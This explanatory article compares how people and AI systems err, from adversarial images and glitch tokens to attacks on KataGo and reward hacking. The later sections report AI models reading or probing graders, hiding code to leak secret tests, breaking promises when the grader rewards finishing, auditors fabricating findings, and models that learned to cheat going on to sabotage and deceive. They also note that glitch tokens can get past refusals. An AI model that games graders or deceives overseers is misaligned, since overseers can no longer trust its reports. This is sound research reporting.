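This bias is very different from the confident wrong label that a network gives. With changes of up to 2, people chose the expected version on 52% of trials in this experiment, while a network that had not helped to make the perturbations did so on 85.3%. Suppose the perturbation decides a share *q* of the choices and the rest are coin flips. Then

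*q* + (1 − *q*)/2 = 0.52, so *q* = 0.04.

By this simple model, the perturbation determined about 4% of people's choices and 71% of the network's. Both versions also showed the same object, so the question gave people no reason to prefer either one. Choosing the more cat-like of two omelette images does not mean that someone believes it shows a cat. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single altered images, the participants made relatively few errors, even with changes of up to 16.

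A small bias could still matter across many people. If a million people were otherwise evenly divided between two options, a shift from 50% to 52% would move 20,000 of them. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make the person seem more trustworthy, but they tested only whether images looked like objects and animals.

### Perturbations made with robust networks

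Image changes made with adversarially trained networks can affect people's judgments, though the experiments so far might suggest that people are nearly immune. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs using both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. People recruited online saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine categories, such as dog, frog and crab.

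Perturbations from an ordinary network hardly affected people. At the largest size tested in the main experiments, perturbations from an adversarially trained network changed about 90% of people's answers. When perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. People still needed perturbations about twice as large as a similar robust network did to reach the same error rate.

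Gaziv and colleagues measured size by the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and their limit was 30. An image had 150,528 numbers, so if the change were spread evenly and each number ran from 0 to 1, each would change by

30/√150,528 ≈ 0.077,

or about 20 on the 0–255 scale. This is more than the largest changes in Veerabadran and colleagues' paired images. Random changes of the same overall size do not stop people from recognising the object, so the direction of the change matters for people as it does for networks.

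It is less clear that these people were making a mistake. If most people see a crab in an altered picture of a dog, the picture may now contain enough of a crab to justify the answer. Elsayed and colleagues anticipated this problem and wrote that studies of people without a time limit would need something other than human labels to define the correct answer.

The result shows that people and robust networks respond to some of the same patterns, but not that they sort images in the same way overall. The title of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reflects this distinction.

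### Measuring whether people and models fail on the same images

Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on completely different images. Error consistency measures how far two observers succeed and fail on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Agreement here means that both are right or both are wrong. If two observers are each 90% accurate and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

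0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If they actually agree on 91% of images, then

κ = (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

If two observers each get 100 of 1,000 images wrong, a κ of 0.5 means they share 55 of those errors, compared with about 10 if their errors were unrelated. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, and a negative κ means they share fewer errors than expected by chance.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, applied this measure to 31 models and an existing set of human answers. People and models had sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. The 14 kinds of distortion included blur, noise and reduced contrast. Most were applied at several strengths, and four people sorted the photographs at each strength.

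A given amount of blur and a given amount of noise may not be equally hard for people. Xu and colleagues therefore ranked the distortions by their effect on human accuracy *a*. They converted accuracy to log odds, ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), and computed

difficulty score = (mean for distorted images − mean for undistorted images) / standard deviation for undistorted images.

For undistorted images, the log odds had a mean of 2.14 and a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that cut accuracy to 70%, where the log odds are 0.85, would score (0.85 − 2.14)/0.28, or about −4.6. A clustering program then divided the scores into four regimes: little or no difficulty, moderate difficulty, severe difficulty, and distortion so strong that people could only guess.

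Under both moderate and severe distortion, people's errors were more consistent with one another's than with those of nearly any model. Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, came closest to people overall. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, resembled people more than vision transformers did under moderate distortion. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them somewhat like words, were closer to people under severe distortion. With severe blur or noise, the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero.

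People and models were more alike in the kinds of mistakes they made than in which images they got wrong. When both misclassified a moderately distorted image, several of the models chose the same wrong category as the person nearly as often as another person would. However, the experiment had only four people per condition, and its vision-language models were versions of CLIP and BLIP, which are older and simpler than the chatbots that now accept images.

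*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a test in which geometric patterns covered photographs at increasing opacity. Human accuracy declined slowly as the opacity increased, while model accuracy fell steeply. At the highest opacity, even the best models misclassified about 13% of the images that people identified correctly.

### Face recognition

In *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025) had two face recognition models judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, a task where a mistake can lead to a wrongful arrest. The researchers then divided all 363 pairs that the models together got wrong, and 180 that the models got right, among 162 people. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers averaged their answers.

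The models mistook two different people for one in 126 pairs, and the human panels repeated only 4.8% of these errors. The panels had more trouble when the models had failed to recognise that two photographs showed the same person. Across all same-person pairs, the panels were wrong about 30% of the time, and they tended to err on the pairs that the models had also got wrong. The 30% rate does not apply to ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included every pair that the models got wrong.

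The same system can therefore make one type of mistake that people rarely make and another that they often make. Many of the models' wrong answers had similarity scores near the middle of the scale, so the scores can help identify some likely mistakes. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues estimate that sending the least certain 10% of pairs to people would raise accuracy from 93.5% by about 3 percentage points. But human review would help less with missed matches than with false matches.

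### Abstract puzzles

On reasoning tasks, the mistakes of people and machines look much more alike. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied errors on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

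The human answers came from more than 1,700 people. The researchers also tested two reasoning models, which are language models that write out many intermediate steps before answering. They ran GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of effort. Qwen3.5-27B solved 80.6% of the puzzles, compared with 59.9% for people on a single attempt.

To infer the rule behind a wrong answer, LeGris and colleagues started with a short program that solved the puzzle. They asked another language model to edit a few lines so that the program would produce the wrong answer, then ran the edited program to check. This worked for about half of the human errors and 51% to 63% of the models' errors.

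In one puzzle, the solver should colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent human mistake matched a program that coloured the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third. About 21% of the human errors that the method could reproduce similarly fitted some examples but not others. The figure was 40% for Qwen3.5-27B on puzzles that both people and models sometimes got wrong.

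People and models also both oversimplified. On the puzzles with human-written solutions, programs that reproduced human errors were 19.1% shorter than the correct programs, compared with 5.2% when the researchers used the same editing method to reproduce correct answers. For the models, the programs behind errors were 12% to 29% shorter than those behind correct answers. GPT-OSS-120B simplified more at lower effort. The most common error in people and in every model was using the wrong feature of the puzzle, such as a shape's position instead of its rarity.

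LeGris and colleagues suggest both people and models settle for a rule that seems good enough because searching for a better one takes effort. The method cannot confirm that anyone followed the inferred rule, since different programs can produce the same wrong answer. It also favours simple explanations, because it can replace or remove lines of a program but not add any. The comparison with correct answers removes some of this bias, but complicated mistakes may be among the half the method could not reproduce.

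People and models still struggled with different puzzles. The correlation between their success rates was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between the different models and effort levels. The second range is higher partly because three of the four versions were the same model.

### Whether adversarial examples have a human counterpart

Adversarial examples have a weak human counterpart under the trigger test. A small perturbation that changes a network's answer can also push people's answers slightly in the same direction, but people with time to look usually still choose the correct label. Larger perturbations made using robust networks can change most people's answers, although some of those images may actually resemble the new category.

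The cause appears to be partly shared, since Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. They list several differences that may explain why networks are affected so much more, including the networks' narrower range of training images, their training only to classify, and their lack of feedback connections. Zhou and Firestone add that some perturbations are too fine for the eye to detect. Dujmović and colleagues point out that limited eyesight cannot explain every case, because some attacks change an object's colour or pose, and people see those changes clearly but ignore them.

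Networks fail in a pattern that has no close human counterpart. People are most easily fooled when they see an image only briefly, and a longer look usually corrects the mistake. A network that runs the same calculation again gets the same answer, often with high confidence. A person with time to examine the image is therefore a more useful check on a network under attack than one who must decide at a glance.

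### Why perception and reasoning give different answers

The two studies' results differ partly because the experiments measure different things. LeGris and colleagues found that people and models made similar kinds of mistakes, while Xu and colleagues mainly measured whether people and models failed on the same images. The studies broadly agree on that narrower question, since the people and models that LeGris and colleagues tested also failed on largely different puzzles.

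Adversarial images exaggerate the difference between networks and people because an attack program searches for the exact change that will fool a network. Nobody chose the grid puzzles that way. For a closer comparison, researchers could search for small changes to puzzles that make a reasoning model fail, then give the changed puzzles to people.

Differences between the tasks may explain the rest. In a grid puzzle, every solver sees the same few examples, and many rules are possible, so a solver that stops searching early is likely to settle on a simple rule that fits some of the examples. Recognising a photograph doesn't require this kind of deliberate search, and an image classifier can rely on non-robust features that people don't notice.

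## Laboratory probes of finished models: glitch tokens and Go

Attack programs find image perturbations by searching for inputs on which a classifier fails. Researchers have run similar searches on finished language models and game-playing programs, and the faults they found are easier to describe. Some language models cannot repeat certain short pieces of text, and a Go program far stronger than any person can lose to an opponent that amateurs beat.

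### How a vocabulary acquires tokens that training misses

Developers usually build a language model's vocabulary separately from the model, using a smaller body of text. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly adds the most frequent pair of neighbouring units to the vocabulary as a new unit. After merging "t" and "h" into "th", for example, it may merge "th" and "e" into "the". It stops when the vocabulary reaches a set size, which was 50,257 tokens for OpenAI's early models GPT-2 and GPT-3.

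A string can be common in the text used to build a tokenizer's vocabulary but almost absent from the text used to train the model. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traced several odd tokens in StarCoder2, a programming model with public data, to a single document each. The Swiss German token "Ostschwizertütsch" came from a document that listed solutions to a word game by dialect. Byte-pair encoding also leaves fragments of longer tokens in the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary contains both " TheNitromeFan" and " TheNitrome", and the shorter token rarely occurs outside the longer one.

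The model stores a row of weights, called an embedding, for each token. In many models, training adjusts a token's row only when the token appears in the text. Otherwise the row keeps its random starting values, or shrinks towards zero if the developers use weight decay, which makes weights slightly smaller at each step. When a user later types the token, the rest of the network receives numbers it was never trained to process.

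### The discovery of " SolidGoldMagikarp"

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) describe in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* how they found these tokens by accident. They had grouped similar embeddings into clusters and were looking up the token nearest the centre of each cluster. The same strange strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space. They found little explanation online, so they asked ChatGPT about them. It answered "distribute" when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "182" when asked to repeat " TheNitromeFan".

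They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens and used text matching to rule out all but a few thousand. They gave the remainder to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which left 374 problem tokens. About 241 of these were fragments that ChatGPT completed into familiar words, such as "physics" for "ysics". The other 133 or so had stranger effects. GPT-3 answered one request with "You're a jerk" and others with variations on "I can't hear you". It produced "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often for " guiActiveUn".

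The answers sometimes changed even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several answers had nearly equal probabilities, so rounding errors determined which one the software picked.

Some of the evasive answers have a simpler explanation than the hostility that the insults may suggest. A commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* asked ChatGPT what one of the strings meant, and ChatGPT asked for more context. When the commenter told it to repeat the question, it produced only "What is?" It had processed the question as if the string were missing. The commenter could not reproduce the insults.

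Other commenters traced several of the strings to usernames on r/counting, a Reddit forum where people count upwards by posting successive numbers. The most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times, often enough for their names to be included in the vocabulary. Developers probably then filtered these posts out of the training text. ChatGPT's behaviour changed within weeks of the discovery, but the problem persisted. In June 2023, Willison (2023) reported in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that GPT-4 read " davidjl", probably part of another r/counting username, as "jndl" or "JDL".

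### Finding glitch tokens from a model's weights

Land and Bartolo developed a three-step method for finding such tokens in models with public weights. First, a program converts each token in the vocabulary to text and back. If a different token comes out, ordinary text can never produce the original. They set aside these unreachable tokens, along with tokens that hold only part of a character, because neither kind is suitable for an automatic test.

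Next, they rank the remaining tokens by an indicator computed from the weights. Most models have separate embedding tables for reading and writing tokens. For these models, the indicator is the length of the token's vector in the reading table, which is usually close to zero if the token hardly appeared in training.

Some models use a single table for both purposes, so the rows of unused tokens change even when the tokens never appear. At each training step, the model must give a low probability to every token except the correct one. This pushes the rows of tokens that are never correct in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the rows of some unused tokens to get **u**, and compute for each token *i*

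*C*ᵢ = 1 − (**e**ᵢ · **u**) / (‖**e**ᵢ‖ ‖**u**‖),

where **e**ᵢ is the token's row. A value near 0 means that the row points the same way as those of unused tokens.

Finally, they test the most suspicious 2% of tokens by putting each one into three prompts that strongly encourage repetition, such as a record of a device that has copied the same input many times. They confirm a token if its predicted probability of coming next stays below 1% in all three prompts.

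To check the method, they applied it to OLMo, a model with public training data. The indicator closely tracked how often each token had appeared in training. Testing nearly the whole vocabulary confirmed 191 tokens, and testing only the top 2% found more than 90% as many. Their results for other models varied widely:

| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Tokens confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
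| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| Llama 2 70B | 32,000 | 639 | 32 |
| Llama 3 70B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 462 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | 151,646 | 2,968 | 2,047 |

The top four rows support the idea that a mismatch between the two bodies of text causes the problem. GPT-NeoX's developers used the same dataset for the vocabulary and the model, and only 10 tokens failed. OLMo's developers reused that vocabulary with different training data, and 178 failed. GPT-J reuses GPT-2's vocabulary and has three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 XL, even though it is larger.

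*GlitchMiner* (2024), which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, uses a model's uncertainty to guide the search. It measures uncertainty by entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where the sum runs over the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many tokens, and glitch tokens had higher average entropy than normal ones. The search program therefore uses gradients to move towards tokens with high entropy.

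### Glitch tokens in newer models

Recent models still have glitch tokens, but the number depends on the definition. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. They classed a token as a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks. Glitch tokens then made up 11.9% of Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary, 13.8% of Gemma 4 31B's and 13.2% of GLM-4.7-Flash's. When only failures to repeat the token were counted, the shares were 6.8%, 8.3% and 7.9%.

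These lower figures are still far above the 0.1% to 1% that Land and Bartolo typically found, but Tang and colleagues used a stricter test, so the difference does not show that vocabularies have become worse. Land and Bartolo's prompts gave the model many copies of the token to imitate, while Tang and colleagues gave it one and required an exact match. Tang and colleagues' count therefore includes fragments such as "rastructure", which resemble the "ysics" type more than " SolidGoldMagikarp".

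The evidence from leading commercial models is less systematic. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) used the public weights of GPT-oss to find suspicious tokens in GPT-5, which has the same vocabulary. When he asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it gave a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The related meaning suggests that the token was rare in training rather than absent. OpenAI's models also failed to translate many of 50 unusual Chinese tokens, but Claude 4 translated them all, so the phrases themselves were not too hard for a language model.

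Tang and colleagues also cite users' posts about GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but these are weak evidence. The GPT-6 post is a bug report about endless repetition, which can have other causes. In *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a user typed "see the below" and a dash, and the model wrote what looked like another user's message. The words and the dash are all common, so undertrained tokens are an unlikely explanation.

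### Repairing glitch tokens

One way to repair a glitch token is to delete the rule that builds it, so that the software splits the string into smaller tokens. When Tang and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.8-27B, the total number of faulty tokens rose. The deletions fixed 41% of the glitch tokens but broke 6.5% of the normal ones, because byte-pair encoding builds long tokens out of shorter ones. Without "rastructure", for example, the software could no longer build "Infrastructure".

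Their own method leaves the vocabulary alone and replaces each glitch token with an equivalent sequence of normal tokens just before the text enters the model. To choose a sequence, a program tries up to eight candidates on 12 test questions and gives each a score:

*U* = fixed/12 − 2 × (broken/previously passed) − 0.02 × (added tokens/8).

Suppose the model passes 4 of the 12 questions with the original token, and a three-token replacement fixes 6 of the other 8. If the replacement breaks nothing, *U* is 0.495. If it breaks one of the 4 that the model used to pass, *U* falls to −0.005, and the program would reject it because it accepts only scores above 0.05. Accepted sequences must also pass seven further questions.

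The replacements repaired 85% of the glitch tokens on average. Since the text stayed the same and only its division into tokens changed, this is also evidence that the failures come from the tokens rather than the text. About 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B cannot be repaired this way because they have no equivalent sequence of normal tokens. Developers must also rebuild the list of replacements whenever they change the model's weights.

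### A superhuman Go program with a basic weakness

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search program explores possible continuations. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

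In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs specifically to beat KataGo. Each attacker started with random weights, played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first faced early versions of KataGo that did little or no search, then stronger ones as its win rate rose.

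The first successful attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search. The researchers stopped it by adding a simple rule against early passing to KataGo, then trained another attacker.

The new attacker exploited a group of stones that forms a ring, which the researchers call a cyclic group. It lured KataGo into forming a ring around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo failed to protect the ring until the attacker was one move away from capturing it. The attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7% at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% at 10 million visits, so extra search reduced the weakness but did not remove it.

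Even amateurs could beat the attacker, so it had not become a better Go player. Training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The same strategy worked against other superhuman Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

### Defences for KataGo

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions that contained cyclic groups. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. For one of these, they ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker to beat the improved KataGo. The defended versions usually beat the attackers they had trained against, but new attackers could still defeat them:

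| Defence | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special positions, December 2023 version | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Special positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| More special positions, May 2024 version | Larger cyclic group | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Final attacker in the series, cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker, cyclic | 512 | 81% |

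In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network's input marks the moves that the rule forbids.

Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. The new program reached professional strength but also lost to cyclic attacks, so the weakness is not specific to convolutional networks. They suggest that self-play may be responsible, because a program whose only opponent is equally strong and assesses groups the same way has little reason to explore unusual positions. But a shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation, because the defended versions trained on many cyclic groups and still failed when the shape changed slightly. People find these variations subtle and about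 equally easy to defend against, and an expert can explain the defence to a novice.

### Unfamiliar words, optical illusions and chess traps

Glitch tokens trigger failures that unfamiliar words usually do not. The follow-up post *SolidGoldMagikarp II* reports that three models could repeat 89% to 100% of nonsense strings but only 20% to 51% of 85 glitch tokens. Nonsense strings cause little trouble because the software splits them into familiar pieces, much as a person sounds out a new word, whereas a glitch token reaches the model as a single piece.

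Judged by its cause, the failure is closer to a reader meeting a written character they have never seen, though a person can usually tell that the character is unfamiliar and copy its shape. Fragments such as "ysics" have a better human counterpart, since people also tend to read a damaged word as the familiar word it resembles.

KataGo's weakness resembles an optical illusion in some ways. Other Go programs share the weakness, just as most people see the same illusion, so a second opinion may not help. The causes may also be similar if KataGo judges groups by a shortcut that works in ordinary games. But people can check an illusion with a ruler, while the search KataGo uses to check its moves often missed the danger. The comparison also fails the trigger test, because cyclic groups do not fool people in this way.

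The human failure with the most similar trigger is falling for a chess trap, which a weaker player can memorise and use to beat a stronger player who does not know it. But the loser can learn from the game and usually recognise similar traps later. KataGo's weights do not change between games, so it can lose the same way every time, and retraining gave it only limited protection against new variations.

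Checking a model against a related one may not expose glitch tokens, because the two can share the same failures. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* describes how OpenAI's instruction-following models shared enough unusual responses with their base models that several could be matched to them. An amateur who knows about cyclic groups could be a better check on KataGo than another superhuman Go program.

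### Frequency and harm in ordinary use

The 72% win rate measures how often the Go attack works when someone uses it, not how likely an ordinary opponent is to stumble on it. Likewise, the number of glitch tokens in a vocabulary doesn't show how often users type them. Such tokens are rare in the training text but could be common in a particular workplace. Tang and colleagues mention product names, database fields and code identifiers as possible sources. Rumbelow and Watkins's list includes "inventoryQuantity", which looks like a field from an online shop's software.

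Tang and colleagues also sampled 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models and tested each token in questions about the thing it names, exact copying and code completion. The models failed at least one of these tasks for 70.7% of the tokens. When the researchers inserted glitch tokens into harmful requests, the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of the requests, compared with 6.1% after the repair, so an attacker might use such tokens to get around a model's refusals.

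These experiments measure the effect of tokens that researchers chose, not how many users received a wrong or unsafe answer or acted on one. A company that runs a model could count known glitch tokens in real requests and check a sample of the answers to estimate how often users are affected.

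## Training experiments with flawed rewards and odd data

Researchers found glitch tokens and KataGo's weakness in models that had already finished training. To see how faults arise, they can also change the reward or the training data and compare the resulting models. In several such experiments, models broke promises or committed sabotage, from causes that would not make a person dishonest.

### Reward hacking

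Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer, but developers can rarely measure exactly what they want. For coding tasks, they usually check whether a program passes a set of tests. A score like this is a proxy:

*R* = *V* + *E*,

where *R* is the reward, *V* is the answer's real value to the developers and *E* is the error in the score. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, whether the score is high because of *V* or because of *E*.

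Suppose *V* and *E* are independent and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 100 answers will score about 3.5 above average, but on average half of that is real value and half is error. In practice, the errors can be far more lopsided. For example, a program that rewrites the tests so that they always pass gets a perfect score but is worthless. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing what the score was meant to measure.

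OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early example. A program trained to earn points in a boat-racing game steered its boat in circles to hit the same targets repeatedly and never finished the race.

Recent language models look for flaws in the scoring more directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, copies saved partway through training, that had received no safety training. In tests designed to reveal the behaviour, two checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader, the program that scores answers, in 39% to 42% of transcripts. They searched for the grader or read its code in up to a third of samples on such tests. These rates do not apply to ordinary use, because the tests gave the models unusual opportunities.

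Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence from newer models. The evaluation group METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. A monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

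Models trained to check other models can also exploit their reward. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate others for hidden behaviour. They first tried one reward based on how concerning the findings were and another for identifying a behaviour they had planted. With these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or present conclusions it had not established. A reward based on comparing two investigations of the same model worked better, but they also had to include harmless models in the training to keep false alarms rare.

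### Teaching to the test and sales quotas

Reward hacking has a familiar human counterpart, and both arise when someone rewards a measure that only partly reflects the goal. Teachers judged by exam results may drill pupils on likely questions and neglect the rest of the subject. Sales staff with a monthly quota may talk customers into purchases they will soon return. An inspector paid for each fault found has much the same incentive as Rosu and Wang's auditor.

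The causes are less similar. A teacher who teaches to the test usually knows that education has another purpose and can choose to teach differently. The boat program had no such knowledge, and Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, notes that it did not even have a concept of a reward. He distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would score highly and acts accordingly. A model can do either without the other. For example, a model that considers cheating on a test but doesn't because it decides the grader would notice is reward-seeking but not reward hacking.

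Some teachers refuse to cheat, and a colleague may report those who do, but every copy of a model has the same learned habits. A training run also tries far more answers than a teacher could try lesson plans, so it is more likely to find a rare flaw in the scoring.

### Why unrewarded traits spread

Training can strengthen traits that the reward ignores, if those traits tend to appear in high-scoring answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the process with a formula:

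Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*).

Here *s* measures how strongly an answer shows a trait, and *T* is the average of *s* over the model's answers. The ratio ω is an answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive if the step tends to favour answers with the trait. This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread through a population.

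Suppose half of a model's answers contain a joke, and a training step makes the answers with jokes 10% more likely and the others 10% less likely. With *s* = 1 for a joke and 0 otherwise,

Cov(ω, *s*) = 0.5 × 1.1 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.05,

so the share with jokes rises from 50% to 55%. The reward may have had nothing to do with jokes. The funny answers may simply have been correct more often. If none of the answers contained a joke, this process could not create one.

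Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with an answer suggested by "another person". The researchers rewarded the model only for correct answers, but varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90% of the time. When tested with wrong suggestions on 512 separate questions, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong one. The formula closely matched how this tendency changed during training.

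Rewards based on users' approval can directly favour flattery. The same process may help to explain odder habits, such as when a reward meant to encourage playfulness led a chatbot to mention goblins repeatedly in its answers.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a related mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to help developers find and address the pressures that cause unwanted traits.

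Reward-seeking may be one of the traits that spread. Højmark and colleagues expect models to rely on it more as reinforcement learning continues, because it leads to high scores across many tasks. Working out what the grader rewards can help on almost any task, whereas a trick for solving one kind of puzzle is useful only for that puzzle.

Højmark and colleagues explain why more varied training, a standard remedy for models that learn the wrong lesson, may fail here. Developers can add tasks on which a crude shortcut scores badly, but a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well on those too.

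### Models that side with their grader

A model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does what its grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. A researcher could write a prompt in which the grader rewards something else, but a capable model might recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained a model further to change what it treats as true about its grader.

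They made two copies of each model and trained them on opposite sets of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One set might describe a grader that prefers double quotation marks in code and users who prefer single ones. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy trained on roughly 9,200 documents, which described only what people and graders preferred and never how AI models behaved, so the copies could not simply imitate an example. The researchers then gave both copies the same coding tasks and computed

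Δ = logit(*R*₁) − logit(*R*₂), where logit(*R*) = ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)).

*R*₁ is the share of programs that use double quotation marks among those written by the copy whose documents said the grader preferred such marks, and *R*₂ is the same share for the other copy. A positive Δ means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models to satisfy the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had been trained to satisfy. The researchers also included a fictional European law on coding style as a control, since it was unlikely to influence a model's behavior.

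Across 14 coding tests, the o3 checkpoints sided more with the grader as training went on. Comparisons that left out the grader changed little. The same trend appeared in a test of honesty, in which a model had made a promise to a supervisor and could complete its task only by breaking it:

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
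|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it trained on any of these documents, so the experiment did not teach it to lie. The model mostly stopped lying once it trained on documents that said the grader rewarded honesty. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise less often, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general.

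Training a model to reward hack made its behaviour depend more on the grader's preference. Switching that preference changed behaviour by 33 percentage points on average in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, compared with 86 points in a version trained to reward hack.

The trend may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, which has public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo and o3 differ in many ways, so the result does not show which part of o3's training caused the effect.

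### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers found that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training went on to sabotage work and deceive people in other settings. Højmark and colleagues interpret findings like this as evidence that a model can learn to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from the task.

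One partial remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers change the training instructions to permit the cheating. The model still learns to cheat, but it no longer learns to do something its instructions forbid. A rough human parallel is poker, where players bluff without becoming less honest outside the game. Højmark and colleagues warn that models trained this way can still generalise badly.

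Training data can cause such effects even without a flawed reward. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model on examples of insecure code, and it also gave worse answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The human comparison is weaker here than for reward hacking, because a programmer who habitually writes insecure code does not usually start giving harmful advice about other things.

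Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage from narrow training is broad but affects some questions much more than others. They tried different training schedules to produce a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. The activations a question produced before the narrow training helped predict how badly the model would answer it afterwards. The training also shifted activations in similar directions for the narrow task and for unrelated questions, which may explain why it is hard to teach the task without causing the broader damage.

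### Traits passed on through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025). They told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes began to name the cat as its favourite animal.

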